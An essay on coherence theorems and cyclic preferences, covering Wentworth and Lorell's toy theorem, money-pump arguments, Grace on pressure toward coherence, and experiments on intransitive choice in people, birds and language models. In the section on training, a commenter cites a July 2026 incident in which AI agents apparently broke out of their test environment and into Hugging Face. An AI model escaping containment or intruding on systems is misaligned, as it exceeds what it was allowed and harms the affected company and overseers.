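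A single condition covers both cases. We can draw an arrow from X to Y whenever the agent is heading for X but could have ended up in Y by taking one different step and then following the policy again. For the policy to be optimal, X must be at least as good as Y for every such arrow. This is also sufficient, because the agent then can't improve on its last step, so it can't improve on the step before, and so on back to the start. Uniform values are therefore the only ones that fit the policy if and only if every final state can be reached from every other by following arrows.

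In an earlier post, *Coherence of Caches and Agents*, Wentworth uses the backward calculation to detect mistakes without knowing what an agent wants. In his example game, a player has ten turns to change a whole number between 0 and 99, and only the final number earns points. Each turn, the player chooses one of four operations, which turn 23 into 23, 25, 22 or 70. So however many points each final number earns, having 23 after five turns must be worth as much as having the best of those four numbers after six. If the player's estimates of these values break this rule, at least one estimate is wrong.

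Wentworth infers that a system with such estimates isn't maximising any utility function over final states. This goes slightly too far, since wrong estimates can still lead to the right choices. If the player doubled every estimate for the sixth turn, the best option would still have the highest estimate. The theorem avoids this problem because it relies only on the choices.

The same post compares two ways of treating ties, using an agent that always swaps a cookie for a carrot, a carrot for a pizza and a pizza for a cookie. If the agent must choose at random between equally good options, no values fit these swaps. If it may break ties however it likes, the three foods can be equally good. The theorem uses the second convention, so it has to exclude as trivial the case where all options have equal value.

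### A beautiful path to a worse hut

The theorem would rule out no policy if the steps along the way could have value too. Suppose the huts are worth 2, 1 and 0, but the path from the west junction to C is so beautiful that walking it is worth 3. Going to C from there is then worth 3 in total, and going to A is worth only 2, so the hiker's original policy is optimal although no two huts are equally good. We can make any policy optimal in this way, by giving each of its steps enough value to outweigh everything that comes later. Shah's history-based function also rewards every step that follows the policy.

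Wentworth and Lorell therefore think that the usual complaint about utility functions, that anything maximises some function of something, misses the point. An agent's behaviour can fail to fit a utility function only if we specify in advance what utility depends on. They specify the final state because they are interested in what they call optimisation at a distance, where an agent acts now to bring about something much later. If no non-uniform function of the final state fits a policy, whatever the agent is maximising must be mostly short-term.

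They compare this with electric fields. One can produce any field by arranging charges, but the possible fields in a vacuum are much more limited. Similarly, an agent can do anything at the moments it cares about directly, but the theorem restricts what it does in between.

A commenter asked whether utility could also depend on the state at one intermediate time. Another participant answered that the theorem could be extended to this case, and to occasional rewards in general, as long as there is plenty of "empty space" in which nothing counts. For example, the hiker could care which viewpoint she stopped at for lunch, but the choices she made after breakfast and before lunch would still have to be consistent with one another. If she cared about every stretch of path, there would be no empty space.

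Many ordinary goals are of this mixed kind. A comment on *Coherence of Caches and Agents* describes Bob, who wants to get out of debt eventually but also wants to act with honour at all times. He may seem inconsistent if we look only at his final bank balance, because he turns down a profitable lie on one occasion and takes the same profit honestly on another. He does plan to pay off his debts, so he isn't merely short-sighted. We can't apply the theorem to him without separately specifying how much he values honour at each step.

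### Losses without a trader

The hiker's choices at different junctions conflict with each other, even though nobody offers her anything and she pays nobody. Wentworth and Lorell regard this as an answer to people who dismiss arguments about cycles because they never meet a money pump.

But without a trader there may also be no loss. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of an agent that always stays in its current state, in a world where it could always move to any other. This policy fits only uniform values. The agent would stay in A when it could have B, and stay in B when it could have A, so A and B must be equally good, and the same goes for every other pair. Yet the agent doesn't seem to waste anything by staying put.

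The owner of the Fabergé egg is a harder case. Suppose she will get just one offer, and keeps what she has unless she prefers the offer. She would keep either the egg or the album if offered the other, so a utility function that fits her policy must give the two equal value. The same is true of the album and the egg less a dollar. So if these are the only three final states, all three must have equal value, although she prefers the egg to the egg less a dollar. Yet her policy never leaves her with something when she preferred the alternative.

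Wentworth and Lorell might answer that coherence is about revealed preferences, which an agent has regardless of its other preferences. Her choices do reveal a conflict in their sense. But this gives her no reason to change them, because the gaps in her preferences explain them and they leave her no worse off. So their theorem is not the kind EJT was looking for, which would show that agents without a utility function are liable to pursue dominated strategies. For any non-uniform values we assign to the final states, some other policy does better from at least one starting point. But which policy does better depends on those values, and it need not be better according to the agent's own preferences.

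The theorem also doesn't always detect waste. Suppose the final state includes the money of the hotel guest who pays a dollar every evening to move to the next room, and her only alternative each evening is to stay where she is. Her policy is then optimal for someone who wants to end up with as little money as possible, so it fits a non-uniform utility function over final states. We can show that she is wasting money only if we add the assumption that she prefers having more of it. Under that assumption no utility function fits, because if she had never moved, she would have been in the same room after three evenings with $3 more.

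So it isn't always enough to specify that utility depends on rooms and money. We may also need to know which way some of the preferences go. A reviewer of *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* uses the theorem to explain his assumption that agents try not to undermine their own goals, and adds that what counts as doing so depends on their goals and environment. This is the right way to use the theorem, but we have to learn the goals from another source.

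### How many policies fail the test

A policy fails completely only if its conflicts involve every final state. Suppose there is a fourth hut, D, which the hiker can reach from all three junctions but never chooses. Her choices among A, B and C still form a cycle, but D can now be worth −1 and the other three huts 0. These values are not uniform, so her policy is no longer among those the theorem picks out. In *Coherence of Caches and Agents*, Wentworth similarly says that the cycle of cookie, carrot and pizza makes the values only "a little more trivial" if many other things can still differ in value.

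Complete failure can be rare. Suppose a world has ten states and a single step, in which the agent can move from any state to any other or stay put. There are 10¹⁰ policies. Any final state the agent chooses must have the highest value, because all the others were available. If the agent chooses each of the ten states from exactly one starting state, they must all have the same value. There are 10! policies like this, or about 1 in 2,800.

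Not all of the other policies are very consistent. An agent with one favourite final state would go there from every starting point, and only ten policies do that. A policy picked at random leads to six or seven different final states on average, and all of them would have to tie as the agent's favourite. So the number of ties a policy requires is more informative than whether it passes or fails.

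The result still holds approximately if the agent makes small mistakes. Wentworth and Lorell point out that if each choice only has to be within some margin of the best, opposite choices between two options show that their values differ by at most that margin, not that they are equal. The margins add up in longer cycles. If the hiker tolerates a loss of one point at each junction, the values of her three huts can differ by up to two points. For example, her policy fits values of 2 for A, 1 for C and 0 for B, because she never loses more than one point at a junction. In a cycle of 101 options, a margin of one cent would allow values to differ by up to a dollar.

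### States that remember

Most of the objections in the comments on *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* concern the final state. One commenter imagines a building with a front door and a side door, each leading to the same two prize rooms. A visitor chooses room A when entering by the front door and room B when entering by the side door. If only the room counts, the rooms must be equally good for both choices to be best. But suppose the final state also includes the visitor's route, and walking straight ahead is worth three extra points. Then "room A from the front door" and "room A from the side door" are different final states, so both choices can be best even if the rooms are not equally good.

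Steven Byrnes, another commenter, added a condition that Wentworth and Lorell had left out. Two choices can conflict only if different routes lead to the same state. If the agent always starts in the same place and no two routes ever merge, only one route leads to each final state, and whatever the agent does, we can say that it wanted to end up where it did. This brings back the problem with whole histories, because a state that records everything is equivalent to a history.

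The actual world may be like this at the smallest scale. Byrnes notes that, given the laws of physics, a preference for never using one's little finger is technically equivalent to some extremely complicated preference about the positions and speeds of air molecules on 1 January 2050. He considers this irrelevant because, as far as anyone can measure, many routes lead to the same result. Someone who cares only about what a ledger will contain in 2050 can do as she likes for 25 years and then hack into it. If nobody could ever alter the ledger, Byrnes would say she really cares about the route.

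This is a sensible way to apply the theorem, but someone has to decide which differences between final states to ignore. Broome and Gustafsson decided which differences between outcomes matter by appealing to what it is rational to care about. Byrnes appeals to what people can measure, which is easier to settle, but the agent may not ignore the same differences.

The commenter keith_wynroe accepted the proof but thought it assumed most of what a coherence theorem should establish. Such theorems usually start with preferences and derive a utility function, whereas this one starts with values for final states and derives which policies suit them. Wentworth replied by citing his earlier argument that optimising part of the world amounts to maximising some utility function over it. The new theorem adds an agent that does the optimising. His reply explains why he starts with values for final states,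 but it doesn't show that a given agent is optimising anything far away.

keith_wynroe also argued that one can describe any system as optimising something at a distance, by looking at its distant effects and choosing a function that ranks those effects highest. Wentworth denied this. Both have a point. If we see the hiker only once, going from the north junction to A, we can always say that A was her favourite. But if we know her whole policy, no ranking of the huts makes it optimal, however strange, because the theorem already allows for every possible ranking. The test therefore needs evidence about what an agent would do from several starting points, and one run of events is never enough.

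His other worry was about artificial intelligence. He said that people who fear a superintelligent system answer the objection that everything maximises utility by falling back on a restricted class of utility functions, without showing that such a system would have one of them. Wentworth replied that a system able to carry out long-term plans must behave approximately as if it were maximising a function of distant things. keith_wynroe agreed that long-term planners are more worrying, but thought it a large step from having preferences about the future to relentlessly maximising some part of it. The theorem doesn't justify that step, because it assumes from the start that the agent cares only about the final state.

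### Fog on the mountain

The hiker always knows where she is and where each path leads. Wentworth and Lorell call their theorem a toy mainly because it leaves out uncertainty. They think it would be easy to allow choices with random outcomes, but much harder to allow the agent to be unsure of its current state, which would break the proof.

Suppose there is fog, and hut A may have flooded. On Monday the hiker meets someone who has just slept there and goes to A. On Tuesday she meets nobody and goes to B from the same junction. These opposite choices don't conflict, because she knew more on Monday. The value of standing at the junction now depends on what she has learned, so we can't calculate it from her position alone. She may also do things just to remember or find out more, such as marking a tree. In the original setting the agent has no memory apart from the state of the world. Wentworth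 and Lorell would like a theorem that derives the agent's probabilities as well as its values, but don't have one.

Some related work studies agents with limited information but doesn't generalise their theorem. *Formalising the intentional stance* (2024) describes a system only by its inputs and outputs and pairs it with an environment that has a criterion of success. If the system is optimal at one step, it is also optimal at the next, though for a different environment. This resembles the backward calculation, in which a good plan for the whole day must contain a good plan for the afternoon. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) examines which policies are optimal for which of these environments. Success may occur at any step and depend on everything that has happened so far, so without further limits every policy is optimal for some environment.

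Other results show what an agent must contain if it performs well. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, proves that an agent whose average performance under uncertainty falls only slightly short of the best must have a model of the world and a memory that works somewhat like a set of beliefs. Goyal and Yadav, in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, consider agents that see only part of their surroundings but can start again from the beginning. They similarly conclude that such an agent must implicitly contain a model that predicts what it will observe if it is optimal for a sufficiently wide range of goals.

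In these two papers the researchers choose the goals and draw conclusions about the agent's knowledge. Wentworth and Lorell start from the agent's choices and ask whether any goal fits them. A hiker who could reach any hut we named, even in fog, would have to know a good deal about the mountain. But we still wouldn't know which hut she prefers, or whether her own choices among the huts form a cycle.

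## Whether pressure against waste removes cycles

The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky uses pizza to explain how a cycle of preferences can cost money. Suppose a diner prefers onion to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. She is about to get a slice of mushroom pizza and pays a penny to switch to pineapple. Before it arrives, the waiter offers to switch her to onion for free, and then to mushroom for free, and she accepts both times. She ends up with the slice she would have had anyway and a penny less.

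Yudkowsky doesn't say which preference she should change, only that some other way of choosing would have saved her the penny. He also predicts that an optimisation process strong enough to remove behaviour clearly worse than some easily found alternative should also remove any cycle that people could have predicted. Shah's post *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, which argued that any behaviour maximises some utility function, describes a similar argument about superintelligent systems. In that argument, the system could spot any such mistake that we could, and would already have corrected it unless the correction wasn't worth the trouble.

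Someone can agree that the diner is irrational and still doubt the prediction, since people keep plenty of habits that cost them a penny.

### How a loss could change an agent

Grace describes three ways the waste caused by incoherent preferences could lead to more coherent ones. The agent may notice the waste and revise its preferences. The people who design it, or a selection process that rewards success, may make it more coherent. Or more coherent agents may outcompete it. She thinks this answers the complaint that every behaviour fits some utility function, because pressure towards coherence can make some kinds of behaviour more likely without ruling any out.

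In one of Grace's examples, an assistant program buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week. It then accepts an upgrade to $7 that adds morning classes, and after that a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The owner now pays $6 a week for a worse membership than the one she had for $5. If the program makes these choices because it prefers better memberships and more money, but weighs the two differently in each comparison, Grace thinks it has a reason to change.

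This assumes that an agent has preferences distinct from its behaviour. Grace illustrates the distinction with two parked cars, each with a couple inside. The first couple is happy just to spend time in the car. The second couple is stuck because one partner wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea. The cars look the same from outside, but we expect the second to drive off once the couple settles the argument.

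The summary Grace wrote for AI Impacts lists conditions that have to hold before an agent changes itself in this way.

- It can detect the problem, which may be hard if the problem lies in how many preferences fit together.
- The realistic chance of a loss is large enough to deserve attention.
- The prospect of a loss motivates it to become more coherent.
- It is able to alter its own preferences.

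The diner could easily meet the first condition, since she has only three preferences to check. A shopper comparing hundreds of brands probably couldn't. The households in the scanner data, whose money pump index averaged about 6%, had little chance of noticing what they lost. The second condition may fail even for the diner, because saving a penny hardly justifies spending an evening thinking about it.

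Grace doesn't claim to know how strong the pressure is. She notes that hundreds of thousands of years have not made people coherent. They still violate expected utility theory in the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between lotteries. She adds that this may be weak evidence about computers, which sometimes do quickly what took evolution and culture a very long time. Other pressures may also have worked against coherence in people, since hypocrisy, for example, can benefit social animals. AI Impacts concludes that the pressure towards coherence may often be too weak to matter.

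### Which preference should go

Grace also doubts whether an incoherent agent should want to reform by its own standards. Suppose someone is indifferent between an apple and $1, and also between an apple and $2. She can buy an apple for $2 and sell it for $1, losing a dollar through trades she was indifferent to, and repeat this until she has no money left. The incoherence can also spread to other goods. If she values a loaf of bread at $2, it is worth both one apple and two apples to her. Grace compares this to logic, where anything follows from a contradiction. If the agent approves of a series of trades equivalent to the loss, it isn't clear why she should object to the loss instead of welcoming it. She might even have as much reason to become less coherent as more coherent.

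This goes too far, because adding up the steps assumes transitivity. The diner's preferences aren't transitive, so she can like each of her three swaps without liking the loss of a penny. If we ask her directly whether she would rather have the mushroom slice with or without the penny, she will want the penny, so she has a reason to avoid the loss. But she can avoid it without giving up her cycle, by refusing the last swap or never trading at all.

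If she does decide to revise them, reversing any one of the three is enough.

| Preference she reverses | Her new ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| Onion over pineapple | Pineapple, mushroom, onion |
| Pineapple over mushroom | Mushroom, onion, pineapple |
| Mushroom over onion | Onion, pineapple, mushroom |

Each topping comes first in one ranking and last in another. She could also drop one of the preferences without reversing it. The lost penny is a reason to leave the cycle, but it doesn't favour any particular way of doing so.

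Grace expects reformed agents to end up close to where they began. If a creature is indifferent to buying a red ball at any price from ten to fifteen blue balls, it will more likely settle on a price of twelve than develop a wish to ride a dolphin. This is plausible for prices, because a range of prices has a middle. But the diner's three new rankings are equally close to her old preferences, unless one of those was weaker than the others. If she would pay ten cents for each of the first two swaps and only one cent for the third, she would probably give up the preference behind the third.

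Grace also argues that more coherent agents tend to pursue their goals more effectively because they waste less. A company that rotates between three chief executives may spend one week expanding into textiles and the next cutting everything outside its main business. It would waste less with any one of them in charge, but that doesn't help the owners decide which to keep.

When somebody else reforms the agent, that person's preferences can determine what changes. Grace imagines an owner who won't pay $13 for a red ball and a program that buys her one for $15 because it values red balls more on Tuesdays. The program's preferences may be coherent, but the owner will still want to change them, because together the two have done worse than they could have. AI Impacts therefore questions whether coherence adds anything to a designer's motives. A designer who wants a system to share her preferences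 will remove its cycles if she has none herself, but she would also replace a coherent ranking that differs from her own.

### Training that penalises circles

A recent comment under Shah's post argues that training removes strategies that run in circles. In reinforcement learning, a system tries various actions, and training makes the ones that lead to higher scores more likely. If the score depends on later outcomes, strategies that run in circles score lower. The commenter thinks that evolution has done the same to living things, which is why in daily life they mostly behave as if they ranked what they want.

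The commenter also considers the reply that a system could prefer histories in which it goes in circles. The commenter argues that training in almost any environment would eliminate such preferences because they waste energy. The commenter cites the July 2026 attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and argues that agents with arbitrary preferences about each step would have been too incoherent to get out of their test environment.

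Another participant answered that the argument needs two parts. The first must show that the agent cares about outcomes, and the second that a highly competent agent of that kind will behave dangerously. Shah argued that the first part is necessary. A system could want only to act at random without planning, and be as good as possible at that. The participant agreed that training can supply the missing part, since developers already train systems to achieve outcomes, especially through reinforcement learning in which a program checks the answers. They strongly expect powerful AI systems to care almost exclusively about outcomes, but think the lack of a proof leaves open other possibilities that matter for making these systems safe.

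The reply is right about the argument's structure, since the appeal to training adds a fact about how people build these systems. The attack on Hugging Face shows that agents can pursue something effectively through a long series of steps, but it doesn't test for cycles in their preferences.

Even when the score depends only on outcomes, training discourages only the circling that happens during training and lowers the score. Suppose developers score a delivery robot on how many parcels it has delivered by evening. If it drives from depot A to B to C and back to A for no reason, it delivers fewer parcels, and training will discourage this. Suppose it also prefers A to B, B to C and C to A when choosing where to park overnight, and all three are equally convenient for the next day's work. This cycle of preferences never lowers its score, so training does not discourage it.

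Training could also remove the waste without removing the cycle in the robot's preferences. The robot might learn never to return to a depot it has left that day. It would then stop driving in circles, but it could still choose A over B, B over C and C over A on three separate mornings.

### How changing preferences can look like a cycle

Measuring how common cycles are requires distinguishing them from ordinary inconsistency. In 1969 Tversky ran an experiment with a series of five lotteries. From 18 volunteers he selected eight who had seemed prone to cycles in a preliminary test, and he had each of them choose between the lotteries in each of the ten pairs 20 times. They often answered the same question differently, so he counted one lottery as preferred to another if a subject chose it more than half the time.

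*Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) gives an example of how Tversky's standard can mislead. A student meets his advisor three times a week and always offers her a choice of two places. Over time, she chooses the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each two thirds of the time. By Tversky's standard she has a cycle, but she always picks the place closer to where she has just been teaching, and that location changes from day to day.

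| Day | Her ranking, closest first |
|---|---|
| Monday | A, B, C |
| Wednesday | B, C, A |
| Friday | C, A, B |

Her preferences have no cycle on any single day. The pattern is the same as in majority voting, with days in place of voters. If she paid a small sum for each change of meeting place, she might pay for A on Monday, B on Wednesday, C on Friday and A again the following Monday. But she would waste nothing, because each payment would get her a shorter walk.

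Regenwetter and colleagues use a stricter test. Any single ranking can agree with at most two of the three preferences A over B, B over C and C over A. So if someone's choices come from a mixture of rankings, the proportions of the time she chooses in line with each of the three can't add up to more than 2. The advisor's proportions add up to exactly 2. A second advisor, who chooses A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time and C over A 30% of the time, has a total of 2.1, which no mixture of rankings can produce.

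When they applied this test to Tversky's eight subjects, six had proportions outside the permitted range, but only one by a statistically significant amount. They also tested 107 data sets that pooled many people's choices, including data from May's study. Twelve fell outside the range. Four of these did so significantly, about as many as one would expect from chance alone.

They then repeated Tversky's experiment with 18 students they had not selected in advance. Each student chose 20 times from every pair in three sets of five gambles. One set was Tversky's with the prizes adjusted for inflation, another had equal average winnings, and the third offered prizes such as sandwiches and film rentals. For each student and set, they tested whether a mixture of rankings could produce the choices. Only two of the 54 tests found a significant violation, both for the same student. In simulations,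 the test detected about 77% of randomly chosen patterns that no mixture of rankings could produce, so a weak test alone is unlikely to explain the result.

Counting cycles would have given a very different impression, because the number of cyclic answers in the data sets that passed ranged from 0 to 55. Regenwetter and colleagues also show that such counts can be unreliable even without chance. Suppose an agent compares 102 options, numbered from 0 to 101, and prefers the higher number in every pair but one. If the exception is that she prefers 0 to 2, there is one cycle of three options, but if it is that she prefers 0 to 101, there are 100.

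Birnbaum (2021), in *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals*, objects that the stricter test can also mislead. The second advisor might always rank A above B above C but make mistakes, perhaps by misreading a message. If she makes mistakes 10% of the time when choosing between A and B or between B and C, and 30% of the time between A and C, she will choose in exactly the proportions that failed the test. People with cyclic preferences can also pass it. Suppose a third of a group has the cycle A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A, another third has the reverse cycle, and the rest rank A above B above C. The proportions then add up to only 5/3, although two thirds of the group have cyclic preferences.

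Still, most attempts to reproduce the early findings had produced few cycles. *Risky decision making* (2016) reports that later studies did not replicate the behaviour, and that few individuals matched the rules of thumb thought to cause it. The disagreement continues because a model in which people compare lotteries one feature at a time fits most of the individual data in six replications of Tversky's task, and many of those people predictably violate his majority standard.

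### Gambles designed to produce cycles

In *Predictably intransitive preferences*, Butler and Pogrebna (2018) thought that earlier researchers had chosen the wrong gambles. They started from a mathematical puzzle that Steinhaus and Trybula published in 1959 and built sets of three gambles like the one below. Each gamble has three prizes, each with a probability of 1/3.

| Gamble | Prizes | Average |
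|---|---|---|
| X | £15, £15, £3 | £11 |
| Y | £10, £10, £10 | £10 |
| Z | £27, £5, £5 | £12.33 |

X pays more than Y with probability 2/3, and Y pays more than Z with probability 2/3. Z pays more than X if Z pays £27, or if Z pays £5 and X pays £3, so the probability is 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/3 = 5/9. Someone who always picks the option more likely to pay more therefore has the cyclic preferences X ≻ Y ≻ Z ≻ X.

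Cyclic preferences aren't always foolish. Butler and Pogrebna imagine a fund manager who rewards a broker for picking the investment that does better. Suppose the broker can earn a bonus on each of three separate comparisons, and the likelier winners form a cycle. Choosing in a cycle then gives her the best chance of every bonus and loses her no money. If she followed a ranking instead, she would have to pick the less likely winner at least once, which would lower her expected bonus.

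They didn't pay their own subjects in this way. They offered 100 students at the University of Warwick eleven such sets of gambles, asked about every pair twice, and let each student play one of her choices for real money. Every student produced at least one cycle. On average, 26.5% of the answers were cyclic in ten of the sets, compared with 6% in the eleventh, a more conventional design included for comparison.

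That average isn't impressive by itself, because people who tossed coins would produce a cycle 25% of the time. But in 1,000 cases, ten sets for each of 100 students, the students gave the same cyclic answers twice 117 times, while coin-tossers would do so about 31 times. The more consistent half of the students also averaged more cycles, 6.2 out of a possible 20 compared with 4.6 for the other half. If carelessness had caused the cycles, one would expect the more consistent students to have fewer.

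The set in the table above produced cycles 59% of the time. Changing rankings can't explain a rate that high. If someone drew one of the advisor's three rankings at random before each choice, she would show one cycle 2/3 × 2/3 × 2/3 = 8/27 of the time and the reverse cycle 1/27 of the time, a third in total, and no other mixture of rankings produces cycles more often. With a mixture of rankings and no mistakes, an option also can't come first more often than it beats any single rival. Yet when Butler and Pogrebna asked for a ranking of all three gambles, the certain £10 came first 48.5% of the time, although the students had chosen it over Z only 35.5% of the time.

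The cycles also depended heavily on the exact prizes. In a similar set, X's lowest prize was £5 instead of £3, and Z's prizes were changed to £30, £3 and £3. The number of cyclic answers fell from 119 out of 200 to 42.

Mistakes are harder to rule out. A student who ranks the gambles consistently, but answers at random when comparing her favourite with her least favourite, will produce a cycle half the time. Birnbaum (2020), in *Reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna (2018) using true and error model*, estimated mistake rates from how often people answered the same question differently the second time. If someone has a fixed preference and makes a mistake with probability e, her two answers will differ with probability 2e(1 − e), because exactly one of them must be a mistake. A mistake rate of 10% therefore produces different answers 18% of the time. Birnbaum let each question have its own mistake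 rate and estimated how many people had each true pattern of preferences.

Birnbaum found convincing cycles in three of the eleven sets. In the set above, he estimated that 51% of the students truly had a cycle, with an uncertainty range of 40% to 62%. The estimates for the other two sets were 34% and 38%. But most of the students with a cycle preferred Y to X, Z to Y and X to Z, which is the opposite of the cycle that picking the likelier winner would produce. He thinks this direction fits better with theories in which people try to avoid regret. Averaged over all eleven sets, about 18% had a cycle in this direction.

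Butler (2020), in *Intransitive preferences or choice errors?*, replied that these results generally support the original evidence, and that he and Pogrebna had been open about which direction the cycles might take. Birnbaum later said they agreed that the gambles had produced systematic violations of transitivity. They disagree about what causes the cycles and how to test for them.

The reanalysis gives some evidence on whether noticing a cycle removes it. Between the two rounds, the students had to rank the three gambles in each set, which forced them to give an answer without a cycle. Ranking the gambles may have unsettled their preferences, but it didn't remove the cycles. In the set above, 33 of the 59 students who had shown the common cycle in the first round gave different answers in the second, while only 13 others switched to it. Yet the total share of cyclic answers stayed at about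 60%, because some students now showed the reverse cycle, which nobody had shown in the first round.

Birnbaum then used the same design with 22 people, asking each person every question 60 times over 30 sessions. Most had preferences consistent with transitivity. Seven showed significant evidence of cycles at least part of the time, and fourteen seemed to change their preferences between sessions. So averaging different people isn't the only cause of cycles of this kind.

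None of these subjects lost money by having a cycle. Butler and Pogrebna, like Regenwetter and colleagues, picked one choice at random and paid the subject according to the gamble she had chosen, so nobody could charge her for a series of trades around the cycle. The experiments show that some people keep a cycle when it costs them nothing. They don't show what those people would do if they lost a penny on each trade, or how long they would take to notice the loss.

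### Animals and natural selection

If evolution removes wasteful preferences, animals should rarely have cyclic ones. Regenwetter and colleagues reanalysed repeated choices by 12 birds from a study by Waite (2001), and four of the birds significantly violated the test for a mixture of rankings. A comparable study of five people, by Tsai and Böckenholt (2006), had no significant violations. These samples are too small to compare species, and a bird, like a person, may fail the test because it makes more mistakes with one pair than with another.

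Natural selection may even favour choices that look cyclic. Houston, McNamara and Steer (2007) argued in *Violations of transitivity under fitness maximization* that an animal's choices can appear intransitive while maximising its fitness (roughly, its success in surviving and reproducing).

Suppose a bird chooses between feeding sites that differ in how much food they offer and how dangerous they are. It should take more risks when it is hungry than when it has eaten well. An experimenter offers it one pair of sites for several days, then a second pair, then a third. The sites on offer affect how well fed the bird is, and this affects which site is better for it, so it might rank the sites differently with each pair. Like the advisor, it could then choose A over B, B over C and C over A without having cyclic preferences at any one time.

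A bird like this wastes nothing, and it would be less likely to survive if it kept the same ranking however hungry it was. Selection acts on the effects of the bird's choices, so it will remove a cycle that uses energy for no benefit but preserve an apparent cycle that comes from adapting to hunger. The claim that evolution gives animals ranked desires is therefore plausible only if the ranking can depend on the animal's condition.

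### Language models

Language models are convenient to study because researchers can ask them thousands of questions and compare models of different ability. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika et al., 2025) reports that when models chose between pairs of described outcomes, cycles were rarer in more capable models.

The same fall in cycles could have several causes. A more capable model may misread the question less often. A model that is less sensitive to which option comes first will also produce fewer cycles, because answers that depend on the order act as random errors when researchers shuffle the options. Or the model may have learned a consistent ranking from text by people who mostly agree about which outcomes are better. The model would not have lost anything by having cyclic preferences in any of these cases.

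Birnbaum's method would help separate mistakes from lasting cycles, since researchers can ask a model the same question many times in different words. To test whether pressure against waste removes cycles, they could take a model with cyclic preferences, train it on tasks in which going in circles lowers its score, and then ask it about pairs of outcomes that weren't in those tasks.
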